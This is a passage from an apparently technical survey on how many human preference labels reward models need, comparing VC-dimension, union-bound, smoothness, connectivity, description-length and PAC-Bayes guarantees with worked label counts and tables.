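- Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, include both softmax and layer normalisation. For a fixed architecture, they prove that the VC dimension grows at most like the fourth power of the input length, which they call n.

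Jiao and colleagues rely on a textbook theorem with explicit constants. If a computation with W parameters evaluates q exponentials, the theorem bounds the dimension by (W(q + 1))² plus a term that is much smaller here. An 8-billion-parameter transformer that has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each and reads 1,000 tokens per response would evaluate about two billion exponentials per comparison. The dimension bound is then about 3 × 10³⁸, and the required number of labels is about 2 × 10⁴². The true dimension may be far smaller. Jiao and colleagues leave open whether the quadratic growth is necessary, and *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) reports that upper and lower bounds still don't match for networks with sigmoid-like operations.

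The fourth power in Dooley and colleagues' result comes from counting exponentials too. There is one for each pair of positions, so their number grows like the square of the input length, and the theorem they use squares that number. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the bound by 16. They also construct transformers whose dimension grows in proportion to the length. This is consistent with the logarithm in Yang and colleagues' result, because the construction uses a different positional encoding for each labelling, whereas Yang and colleagues keep the encoding fixed. Dooley and colleagues don't specify how the constants in their bounds depend on the transformer, so their result gives no label count. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) shows that the pseudo-dimension of a fixed softmax architecture is finite. That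 gives no label count either, because a finite dimension guarantees that enough data will suffice but doesn't determine how much is enough.

Yang and colleagues also study transformers that write out a chain of reasoning before answering, as generative reward models do. Writing T′ extra tokens replaces T with T + T′ inside the logarithm, so it barely changes the number of examples needed. But this result assumes that the training data include the full reasoning and that some transformer in the class reproduces every token of it. Human preference labels come without reasoning and contain disagreements that no model could reproduce. Yang and colleagues list the number of examples needed to learn from final answers alone as an open problem.

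### Three label counts

At ε = 0.05, the standard theorem requires about 8,000 comparisons per unit of dimension. The simplest reward model is a linear layer on top of a frozen network that turns each response into 4,096 features. If the developers fixed those features without using the preference labels, only the linear layer counts toward the dimension. Its constant term cancels when two responses are compared, so the dimension is 4,096 and the theorem requires about 33 million labels. With the 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference, the main term of the guarantee is 0.82, so zero training error would guarantee only a population error below 82%.

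The network with 10 inputs and 13,249 parameters has a dimension of at most 716,000 on comparisons, which gives a requirement of 5.7 billion labels. Most of that requirement comes from using the dimension to bound the number of patterns Π(n). The theorem uses the dimension only for this step, and Bartlett and colleagues' proof bounds Π(n) directly. Using that bound reduces the requirement to about 600 million labels.

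The label count for the 8-billion-parameter transformer can only be estimated roughly. With 32 layers and a context of 8,192 tokens, LW log₂(TW) is 1.2 × 10¹³. Yang and colleagues don't give the constant in front of this term. If it is set to 1, and softmax, normalisation and gating are ignored, the estimate is about 10¹⁷ labels, which would take all eight billion people alive more than 20 years at one comparison a minute each, day and night.

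A union bound over every setting a computer can store is a cruder method, but it gives smaller label counts in all three cases. At 16 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model has N = 2^(128 billion) settings, and n = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²) comes to 1.8 × 10¹³ labels, about 5,000 times fewer than the estimate from the dimension. The union bound is also fully proven for real transformers, because it doesn't depend on how the network computes its scores. The standard theorem gives a larger count because its constants and its allowance for weights with infinitely many digits add more labels than it saves by not counting every setting separately.

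| Reward model | Bound on the dimension | Labels, from the dimension | Labels, from counting 16-bit settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on 4,096 frozen features | 4,096 | 33 million | 9 million |
| ReLU network with 13,249 parameters | 716,000 | 5.7 billion | 29 million |
| Transformer with 8 billion parameters | about 10¹³ (constant set to 1) | about 10¹⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹³ |

All these figures are for a tolerance of five points. At two points, the figures in the last column are 6.25 times as large, and those in the column before it are about 7.5 times as large.

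### How much a better theorem could save

For the small ReLU network, the crude count improves on the standard theorem by a factor of almost 200. The lower bound limits how much further a better proof could reduce the number of labels, because guaranteeing a gap under five points for every distribution takes at least about 64 labels per unit of dimension. The digit-reading network with 13,249 parameters can order 76,293 comparisons in every possible way, so it needs at least 4.9 million labels. Its stored weights need only seven digits, so the construction works with 16-bit storage. The best possible guarantee for networks of this size therefore requires between 4.9 million and 29 million labels, and the lower figure is 120 times the size of HelpSteer3-Preference.

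Suppose the transformer's dimension were only equal to its number of parameters, far below what the theorems for ReLU networks suggest. At 64 labels per unit of dimension, it would still need 500 billion labels, over ten million times as many as HelpSteer3-Preference has.

The linear layer is the exception, because at 64 labels per unit it would need about 262,000 labels, which a well-funded team could collect. It is unknown whether any proof can get close to that number, but better constants would be worth having for models of this kind.

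All these lower bounds concern worst-case data, in which the network has to memorise each pair separately. Human preferences have patterns that the network can learn instead.

Pseudo-dimension is better suited to questions about what a network can represent. For example, *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (Achour, Foucault and colleagues, 2022) uses it to prove how large a network must be to approximate every function in a given class to a given accuracy. Pseudo-dimension doesn't describe which function a network will learn from real data.

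### Random labels and the dispute over uniform convergence

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images in ten categories, then replaced the correct labels with random ones and trained the same networks again. The networks still reached zero training error, but their accuracy on new images was no better than chance. When trained on the correct labels, one of these networks, with about 1.6 million parameters, classified around 86% of new images correctly even without the usual techniques for preventing overfitting.

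The training error was zero in both cases, so neither training error nor network size could explain why one model worked and the other didn't. The experiment also limits what any distribution-free theorem can guarantee, because the theorem must also hold for the random labels, where the gap between training and population error was 90 points.

Developers can run the same test on a reward model by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of the training pairs and training again from the same starting point. Every model has a population error of 50% on such labels. If the training error still falls close to zero, no guarantee that covers all label distributions can bound the gap between training and population error much below 50 points for that architecture and number of labels. Failing to fit the random labels would be less informative, because the training algorithm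 may have missed weights that do fit them.

Many theorists responded by looking for smaller classes. Training might reach only a small subset of the networks an architecture allows, such as those with small weights, and uniform convergence might hold within that subset. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019) that uniform convergence can fail even if the subset contains only the networks the training algorithm produces.

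In one of their examples, two classes of points lie on spheres of slightly different radius in 1,000 dimensions. They trained a large ReLU network to tell the spheres apart, and its error on new points was low. They then moved every training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified nearly all of the moved points, yet these points are exactly as likely a sample as the original training set. So for nearly every network that training produces, there is a plausible sample on which its measured error is close to 100%, even though its population error is close to zero. Any uniform-convergence bound is therefore nearly vacuous here.

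Real networks may still have useful guarantees, because the spheres are an artificial task and the argument applies to two-sided bounds, which must also rule out samples that make a good network look bad. Developers worry about the opposite case, in which a bad reward model has a low training error.

Later work found ways around the problem in particular settings, mostly linear ones. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, 2020) proposes using uniform convergence to bound the error of a simpler substitute for the trained model, then bounding the difference between the two separately. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro, 2020) studies a linear regression problem in which ordinary uniform convergence fails, and shows that it succeeds when restricted to models that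 fit the training data perfectly. Neither paper provides a label count for a large reward model.

Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025) goes further in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different*, arguing that older theory already accounts for the random-label experiment. A model class can be large enough to fit noise and still favour simple solutions when those fit the data. One kind of bound Wilson points to is a variant of the union bound. Before seeing the labels, the developer gives simpler models a larger share of the failure probability δ, rather than dividing it equally among all N settings. The required number of labels then depends on how long the trained model's description is in a code chosen in advance. A network that has memorised random labels needs a long description, so its guarantee is weak.

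With 100,000 comparisons, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this bound covers any reward model that can be described in up to about 700 bits. That is enough to write out only 44 parameters in full at 16 bits each.

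## Error bounds proved for reward models themselves

The theorems covered so far hold for any labels, even random ones. Several newer theorems are specific to preference data and assume that people choose according to a true reward, usually through the Bradley-Terry model, and that this reward is smooth or linear. For neural networks, these theorems contain constants that nobody can measure, so they can't be used to calculate how many labels are needed. For a linear layer on 4,096 frozen features, they give about 39 million labels at a tolerance of five percentage points, compared with 33 million from the standard theorem.

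### Smooth rewards

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove the theorem closest to this problem in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. In their setting, a ReLU network learns from n comparisons by minimising the usual loss. Every prompt has the same fixed set of possible responses, and the true reward of each response is a smooth function of d features. The smoothness β is roughly the number of bounded derivatives this function has. The estimation error is the squared difference between learned and true scores, summed over the responses and averaged over prompts.

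Ignoring logarithmic factors, this error falls like n^(−β/(d+2β)). A larger network can approximate the true reward more closely but has more freedom to fit noise, and the proof balances these two effects. Luo and colleagues measure that freedom with covering numbers, which count how many networks it takes to come close to every network in the class. Like the pseudo-dimension, the logarithm of this count grows like the product of the number of parameters, the number of layers and a logarithmic factor. The proof is therefore another uniform-convergence argument, in which the smoothness of the true reward limits how large the network has to be.

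With d = 10 and β = 2, the exponent is 1/7, so halving the estimation error takes 2⁷ = 128 times as many labels. With 4,096 features, it takes 2²⁰⁵⁰ times as many, a number with more than 600 digits. A smoother reward raises the exponent but also increases the constant in front, which contains the factor d^(⌊β⌋+1). For 10 features, raising β from 2 to 10 reduces the label multiplier from 128 to 8 but increases this factor from 1,000 to 100 billion.

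The constant matters even at β = 2. With every unspecified factor set to 1, the bound on the squared error is about 2 million at 40,476 comparisons, the size of HelpSteer3-Preference. That error can't exceed 32 when a model chooses between two responses and all scores lie between −2 and 2. The bound falls to 1 only at about 10⁶⁵ labels. The theorem also prescribes the network's size, which for 10 features and 40,476 comparisons would be about 75,000 layers, each a million units wide, with 8 × 10¹⁶ parameters in total.

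Luo and colleagues' own simulation used much smaller networks. It had 10 features, two possible responses and 16,384 training comparisons, with labels that followed the assumed preference model exactly. They varied the width from 4 to 4,096 units and the depth from 3 to 13 layers, giving networks of 64 to about 20 million parameters, and trained each one 50 times. The largest network had about 1,200 parameters per comparison. Performance improved with network size up to a point, then worsened, but a broad range of sizes came close to the best result.

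The parameter count was therefore a poor predictor of the number of labels needed on this simple task, even though a pseudo-dimension bound depends heavily on that count.

### Clear preferences

Choosing the best response depends only on the order of the scores, so Luo and colleagues also bound the regret, which is the average true reward lost by picking the response with the highest learned score.

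The proof splits the prompts by whether the best response is ahead by less or more than a gap η. A wrong choice on a prompt of the first kind loses at most η. Up to constants, a wrong choice on the second kind requires a scoring error of at least η, which can happen on at most a share E/η² of prompts, where E is the squared estimation error. Choosing η to balance the two losses gives a regret of order E^(1/3).

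If close comparisons are rare, the first group is small and the bound improves. The margin condition limits the share of prompts on which the best response's chance of beating a given alternative is within t of 50%. That share must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)), where α is between 0 and 1. If the chance is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50% and 100%, α is 1/2. Under the margin condition, the regret is of order E^(1/(3−2α)).

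| Margin condition | Regret in terms of E | Labels needed to halve the regret bound (d = 10, β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | E^(1/3) | 2.1 million times as many |
| α = 1/2 | E^(1/2) | 16,384 times as many |
| α close to 1 | E | 128 times as many |

The multiplier of 2.1 million is partly an artefact of the proof. A network scores a worse response above the best one only if its errors on the two scores add up to at least the gap in true reward. The regret on any prompt is therefore at most the sum of two scoring errors, and its average is at most √(2E). This bound needs no margin condition and lowers the multiplier to 16,384. Luo and colleagues' version of the margin condition improves on this bound only when α is above 1/2.

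In a second experiment, they replaced the preference probabilities of 10% to 80% of the training pairs with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret rose and became more variable as more pairs were changed. This is good evidence that uninformative labels hurt, but it doesn't test the margin condition itself, because the true rewards stayed the same.

### How much faster the rates could be

The multiplier of 128 for the estimation error is probably too high as well. *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves a faster rate for a related problem, in which each item has a numerical label and a ReLU network predicts the difference between two labels. The proof uses the pseudo-dimension to bound covering numbers, and also uses the fact that the excess loss varies less as a model gets closer to the truth. The error then falls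 like n^(−2β/(d+2β)), which matches the best possible rate for ordinary regression. At this rate, halving the error in the same example takes about 11 times as many labels, but with 4,096 features the multiplier is still over 10³⁰⁸.

Sun and colleagues analyse reward networks that take a language model's embeddings as input. With 10 features and β = 2, halving their bound on the error in predicted probabilities takes 11 to 64 times as many labels, depending on how regular the true probabilities are. The theorem doesn't give a label count, because it holds only for "sufficiently large n" and doesn't specify its constants.

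They also show that an error in a predicted probability p is multiplied by 1/(p(1−p)) when converted to a score error. The factor is 4 for an evenly split pair and about 100 for a pair on which 99% of people agree. They therefore recommend comparing responses of fairly similar quality, whereas Luo and colleagues stress the value of clear preferences. Both can be right, because near-unanimous labels make it easy to learn which response is better but hard to learn by how much.

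### Which pairs people compare

Luo and colleagues' bound also depends on how the comparisons link the responses. Suppose annotators compare response A with B and B with C 5,000 times each, but C with D only once. D's score then depends on a single judgement, however many labels the first two pairs receive.

One can measure this with a graph in which each response is a point and each compared pair has a link weighted by its share of the comparisons. The second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, λ₂, is close to zero when some responses are only weakly connected to the rest. The bound on the squared error is proportional to 1/λ₂. In the example with one comparison of C and D, 1/λ₂ grows in proportion to n, so adding labels to the other pairs makes the bound worse. For 100 responses, 1/λ₂ is about 50 if annotators compare all pairs equally often, and about 100,000 if they compare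 each response only with its neighbours in a chain.

Real preference data don't come from a fixed set of responses. If each response appears in only one comparison, the comparison graph consists of separate pairs and λ₂ is zero. Sun and colleagues note that estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons. For the 80,952 responses in the 40,476 comparisons, that is about 915,000 comparisons if the constant is 1.

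In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) extend connectivity to models that score responses by shared features, as reward models do. For any two reward models in a class, they divide how much the models' score differences diverge on the training pairs by how much their scores diverge on the test responses. The connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. If it is low, two models can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree about the test responses.

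Their accuracy guarantee has the form

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs whose true scores differ by at least k) − D · C / (k² · connectivity),

for whichever k gives the best result. C measures the richness of the class and shrinks as labels are added, and D is an unspecified constant. Large margins help because a pair with a wide gap in true score keeps its order despite moderate errors.

They tested this on four public datasets. For each dataset, they trained a linear layer on 10,000 pairs, using frozen embeddings from the open language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They evaluated all the models on responses from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose collection, with labels from a strong existing reward model.

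| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

With the same number of labels, accuracy varied by eight points across datasets. SHP gave higher accuracy than the two safety-oriented datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But HH-RLHF has nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and gave no higher accuracy. Four datasets are too few to tell how well connectivity predicts accuracy.

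These results are also much better than any of the bounds guarantee. The embeddings have 4,096 features, so at 10,000 comparisons the main term of the standard theorem is about 1.25, which makes the bound vacuous. Pukdee and colleagues' bound divides the error term by the connectivity, which increases it by a factor ranging from about 660 for SHP to about 12,000 for PKU-SafeRLHF.

The way developers generate pairs affects both margin and connectivity. In a follow-up, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar study a common method that draws several candidate responses, picks the best and pairs it with one of the others. More candidates widen the margins but concentrate the comparisons on the best responses, which reduces connectivity. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with 16 candidates each gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with two.

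The method uses 2,048 pairs instead of 8,192, but someone has to find the best of 16 candidates for each pair. Pukdee and colleagues count this as log₂ 16 = 4 comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament with 16 entrants, which has 15 matches. The 2,048 pairs would therefore take 30,720 human comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs. The method saves labour only if people can pick the best of many candidates at a glance, as they perhaps can with images.

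### Preferences that no score can represent

More labels can't correct a wrong assumption about how people choose. Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank three responses as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of the annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A rule that judged each pair separately could agree with 67% of the labels. A reward model has to put the responses in a single order, so it gets at least one pair wrong and agrees with at most 56%.

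Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this problem in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their main results also cover reward models, because DPO uses the same loss and gives each response an implicit score. For any three responses A, B and C, they add the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each term is a difference of two scores, so the sum is zero. In the example above it is 3 ln 2, or about 2.1. The triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over random triples.

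The triangle-curl can be positive even without a cycle. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model implies that 84% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 75%, no set of scores fits all three pairs. A reward model can still rank A, B and C correctly, but some of its predicted probabilities will be wrong.

Wills and colleagues split the excess logistic loss, the loss above the lowest that any pairwise predictor could achieve, into three parts. The first shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as labels accumulate. The third depends only on people's preferences and is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. They also prove a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl, so some excess loss is unavoidable unless the triangle-curl is zero. This lower bound is very weak, because if the scores lie between −5 and 5, it is less than a billionth of the triangle-curl.

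An experiment by Pukdee and colleagues shows the same effect. They trained small networks on artificial preferences among 16 items, increasing the number of labels from 128 to 131,072. When the preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, the average error in predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When they altered the preferences so that no scores could fit them, the error fell from 10.2 to 6.6 points. The learned scores converged to the same values in both cases, so the remaining difference came from the model's form.

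### From logistic loss to accuracy

Many of these theorems bound the logistic loss or the scores, while developers usually report accuracy. Wills and colleagues connect the two through a standard calibration inequality:

lost accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess logistic loss).

Lost accuracy is measured against the best possible pairwise predictor, which itself disagrees with some labels. An excess loss of 0.005 allows accuracy to be 10 points lower than that predictor's, even though 0.005 is small compared with the total loss of 0.69 from random guessing.

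A bound on a reward model's excess loss is much more useful when people have clear preferences. If people split 55–45 on every pair and a model predicts just under 50% for the more popular response each time, it misorders every pair with an excess loss of only 0.005. It agrees with 45% of the labels when 55% was possible. If people split 90–10 instead, misordering a pair adds at least 0.37 to the loss on that pair. An average excess loss of 0.005 then means that at most 1.4% of pairs are misordered, which lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

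Without an assumption of that kind, the inequality limits lost accuracy to five points only if the excess loss is at most 0.00125. With scores between −5 and 5 and δ = 0.05, the term for chance variation in Wills and colleagues' bound falls to that level only at about 470 million comparisons. This term doesn't depend on the network, so their theorem can't guarantee this accuracy with fewer comparisons, even for the smallest network. The bound also adds terms for the size of the network and the triangle-curl.

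### Linear rewards

Linear models avoid the extreme dependence on the number of features. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true reward is a linear function of d known features, such as the output of a frozen language model. The typical error in the predicted score differences on the compared pairs is at most a constant times √((d + ln(1/δ))/n). Halving this bound takes four times as many labels, whatever the number of features. When annotators rank K responses, n is the number of rankings, even though each contains K(K−1)/2 pairs.

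To get a label count, a developer needs the constant. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give one in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For linear rewards, their bound on the root-mean-square error in the score differences is

(1/ζ) · √((d + 2√(d ln(2/δ)) + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n),

where ζ is the smallest value that p(1−p) can take for any predicted probability p. If two scores never differ by more than 2, p lies between 12% and 88% and ζ is 0.105.

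The excess logistic loss is at most an eighth of the mean squared error in the score differences, so by the calibration inequality, the lost accuracy is at most half the root-mean-square error. Guaranteeing a drop in accuracy of at most five percentage points this way requires a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1. With 4,096 features and δ = 0.05, this takes about 39 million comparisons. The guarantee covers only new judgements on the same pairs, and extending it to new pairs would take more comparisons.

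The count depends heavily on the range of the scores. If they can differ by up to 10, it rises to 2 × 10¹⁴, because the bound treats every pair as if it were the most lopsided one allowed. A standard approximation for maximum likelihood avoids this worst-case treatment. When n is much larger than d and the model's assumptions hold, the average excess logistic loss is about d/(2n). That would reduce the count to about 1.6 million, but without a guarantee.

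Even an accurate linear model can lead to bad choices. Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which always picking the highest-scoring response loses at least 0.1 in average true reward, for every n above 1. The data may contain so few comparisons of some response that it gets a high score by chance. This response adds little to the error on the compared pairs, but a policy that maximizes the score will choose it. Zhu and colleagues therefore lower the scores of responses that the data cover poorly. Under a coverage assumption, the loss then shrinks like √(d/n).

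### Constants that a developer can't know

Chen and colleagues call existing bounds for general reward models "uncomputable" because they depend on the unknown best parameters or on the complexity of the model class. Their own bound uses the learned parameters instead, but it requires the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the gradients of the score differences to be above zero. The matrix has one row and one column per parameter, and each comparison adds at most one to its rank. With fewer comparisons than parameters, the smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero and the bound gives no guarantee. An 8-billion-parameter model would need at least 8 billion comparisons for the bound to apply.

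Even that isn't enough for ReLU networks. Doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves every score unchanged. Comparisons can't detect this change, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero for any n. The theorem also assumes smooth second derivatives, which ReLU networks don't have.

Chen and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated running robot, using a reward network with 84 parameters. After training on 100 comparisons, the network ordered 73% of pairs correctly. Adding 50 samples chosen at random raised this to 77%, while adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96%. This suggests that choosing comparisons well can matter more than collecting more of them, but the network was tiny and the labels came from a known reward function.

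A developer who wanted to use the theorems in this section would need the following quantities:

| Quantity | Theorems that use it | Can a developer find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness and range of the true reward | Luo and colleagues; Sun and colleagues; Wills and colleagues | No, because nobody observes the true reward |
| Unspecified constants | Luo and colleagues; Sun and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues; Pukdee and colleagues | Only by reworking the proofs |
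| Margins between true scores | Luo and colleagues; Pukdee and colleagues | Roughly, from repeated judgements of the same pairs |
| Connectivity | Pukdee and colleagues | Yes for a linear layer, given a sample of the responses that matter |
| Triangle-curl | Wills and colleagues | Not yet; they leave an estimator to future work |

Luo and colleagues think the margin condition can be checked, because developers can estimate how often one response beats another. But distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split takes nearly 400 judgements of a single pair. Estimating the triangle-curl directly would take repeated judgements of all three pairs in many triples, which most datasets lack.

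## Pretrained and selected models: where the fixed-architecture assumption fails

The standard theorem assumes one architecture, chosen before anyone collects the data, and covers every setting of its weights. But developers of reward models start from a pretrained language model and change it a little, often by training only a small part of it, and they choose the base model, its size and the stopping point after seeing results. Training fewer weights makes tighter bounds possible, and choosing from a list fixed in advance loosens them only slightly. The tightest bounds computed for fine-tuned language models depend on the number of bits needed to describe the change from the base model. With 50,000 comparisons, keeping the gap between training error and expected error on new comparisons to at most ten percentage points allows about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes, for that change.

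### Training part of the network

Freezing the base model and training only a linear layer on 4,096 features lowers the standard theorem's requirement to about 33 million labels. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common compromise between that and training everything. It freezes each weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, thin matrices of width 16 hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) counts 8.4 million trainable parameters in a LoRA update to two matrices in each of the 32 layers of Llama-2, an open language model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters.

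The region-counting argument for ReLU networks treats frozen weights as constants, so only trainable parameters add to the bound on the dimension. Multiplying two trainable matrices raises the degree of the polynomials, but the degree appears only inside a logarithm. Adapting only the last few layers lowers the bound further, because parameters in later layers are counted fewer times. At 16 bits per parameter and a tolerance of five points, counting the possible settings of the 8.4 million trainable parameters gives about 19 billion labels, compared with 18 trillion for all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model.

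These savings disappear if developers fine-tune the whole network on their comparisons, freeze it, and then fit a new final layer to the same comparisons. The weight count in the theorem must then include every weight the comparisons influenced.

### Choosing an architecture after seeing results

Suppose a developer trains k architectures and keeps the one that looks best. Apply the standard theorem to each architecture with a failure probability of δ/k. By the union bound, the chance that any of the k guarantees fails is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in every architecture satisfies

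population error ≤ training error + √(2P ln(en/P) / n) + √((ln k + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

where P is the dimension of that model's own architecture. The choice adds ln k under the last square root. With 50,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.5 points for one architecture, 0.9 points for a hundred and 1.3 points for a million.

The developer doesn't have to train all k candidates, but has to fix the list before collecting the data. The same argument covers choices made step by step. A developer who looks at the results ten times and picks one of three changes each time could end up with any of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 architectures, and ln 59,049 is only about 11. The argument doesn't cover a developer who invents new options in response to the data, because those options weren't on a list fixed in advance. Choosing when to stop training needs no further correction, since the theorem already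 covers every weight setting that training passes through. However, choosing a checkpoint on held-out data makes the held-out set less independent of the chosen model.

The shares of δ needn't be equal. A developer could give the j-th architecture a share of δ/(j(j+1)). These shares add up to at most δ, even if the list of architectures is infinite, and choosing the j-th architecture then adds ln(j(j+1)) to the ln(1/δ) term in the bound instead of ln k.

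### Charging for description length

The same device gives the bound that Wilson points to, in which models with shorter descriptions get larger shares of δ. Fix a code in which no model's string of bits is the beginning of another's. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−C) over all models is at most 1, where C is the length of a model's string. Give each model a failure probability of δ · 2^(−C). Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that a given model's training error is at least ε too low by e^(−2nε²). Setting that equal to the model's share gives

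population error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The gap thus depends on the code length divided by the number of comparisons. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) uses a bound of this form. If the base model was fixed in advance, the string only has to describe the update, because anyone decoding it already has the base model's weights.

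For 50,000 comparisons and a gap of 0.10, 2nε² is 1,000. Subtracting ln(1/0.05), about 3, and dividing by ln 2 leaves 1,438 bits. Stating the length of the string takes about 17 of these, and the rest are enough for 88 parameters at 16 bits each or about 700 at two bits each. A gap of 0.05 allows 356 bits and a gap of 0.02 allows 53, including the bits that state the length.

An ordinary LoRA update to Llama-2 has 8.4 million parameters. Even at one bit per parameter, it would be over 5,800 times as long as the ten-point budget allows.

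A sharper inequality helps when the training error is low, because an error rate near zero varies less from sample to sample than one near 50%. The inequality used in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) would allow 7,600 bits for a reward model with no training errors and a certified error of 10%. But a reward model fitted to noisy human choices might misorder 25% of its training pairs. Certifying an error of at most 35% then allows about 1,660 bits, not much more than Hoeffding's inequality allows.

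This calculation, like the count of 16-bit settings, applies to any network, including those with softmax attention, gated units or layer normalisation. Lamb and colleagues also point out that the code can include the choice of configuration. Recording which of a thousand settings was chosen takes ten bits, which is the ln k term expressed in bits instead of nats.

### Base models that have seen the comparisons

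The code length can leave out the base model only if that model is independent of the comparisons. Suppose its pretraining text included all 50,000 comparisons with the annotators' choices, and it memorised them. A 100-bit update might then be enough to make it recall the choices, which would bring the training error to zero. The formula would give an error of at most 2.7%, but the reward model might do no better than chance on new pairs. The bound would fail because the base model's weights contain information about the labels that the code length doesn't count.

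The base model may contain a great deal of information about the kind of data it will be tested on. The theorem requires the model to be independent of the sample but not of the distribution, a distinction Lamb and colleagues make. A language model that has learned, from other text, that people dislike rude answers is therefore a legitimate starting point, and that earlier learning is why a short update may be enough.

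In an intermediate case, the base model was pretrained on the prompts and responses but not on the choices. Given the texts, the choices are still independent of the base model's weights, so the bound holds for fresh judgements of the same pairs. It no longer covers new pairs, because the model may score text from its pretraining data differently from new text.

Standard-theorem guarantees that count every weight still hold under such overlap, because they cover any weight setting however the developer arrived at it, but guarantees for frozen features or short updates do not. The simplest remedy is to collect the comparisons after the base model's weights are final. Developers who use public data usually have to assume independence without being able to verify it. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware of their benchmarks being in the training data of the models they tested. One benchmark,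 BeaverTails, had been public for about two years when Qwen3Guard, one of the tested model families, came out.

### Charging for distance from the start

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the single model with a probability distribution over models. The developer fixes a distribution P, called the prior, before seeing the data, and may choose any distribution Q afterwards. The price of Q is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P, which is zero if the two are equal and grows as Q concentrates on models that P made unlikely. A classic version, due to David McAllester, guarantees that

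average population error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / (2n)),

where both averages are over models drawn from Q. If Q puts all its weight on one model and P gives that model a probability of 2^(−C), the divergence is C ln 2, and the result is the description-length bound with a slightly larger confidence term.

The framework can also give a guarantee when fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance from the base model. Let P be the base model's weights with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each weight, and let Q be the fine-tuned weights with the same kind of noise. The divergence is then the squared distance between the base and fine-tuned weights divided by 2σ², so the number of parameters does not appear in it. With 50,000 comparisons, a gap of ten percentage points allows a distance of about 44σ.

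The number of parameters still matters because the guarantee covers the noisy model, and the total noise grows with the number of weights. In a network with 8 billion weights, the noise vector has a length of about 89,000σ, or 2,000 times the permitted length of the update. The reward model has to keep ordering pairs correctly after a random disturbance of that size. It could do so, since most random directions may have little effect on the scores, but if it can't, a short update doesn't make this bound useful.

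Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, give a PAC-Bayes theorem for a reward model. Their network turns each prompt into a distribution over the importance of several objectives, and each response into a distribution over semantic features, then computes the score from random draws. For N comparisons, the gap in their theorem is

√((D + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln N + 8) / (2N − 1)),

where D adds up, over all N training comparisons, the KL divergences between these distributions and fixed priors. D therefore grows with the data. If each comparison contributes 2 nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits, the gap is about 100 points however many comparisons there are. A gap of ten points would require an average contribution of at most 0.02 nats.

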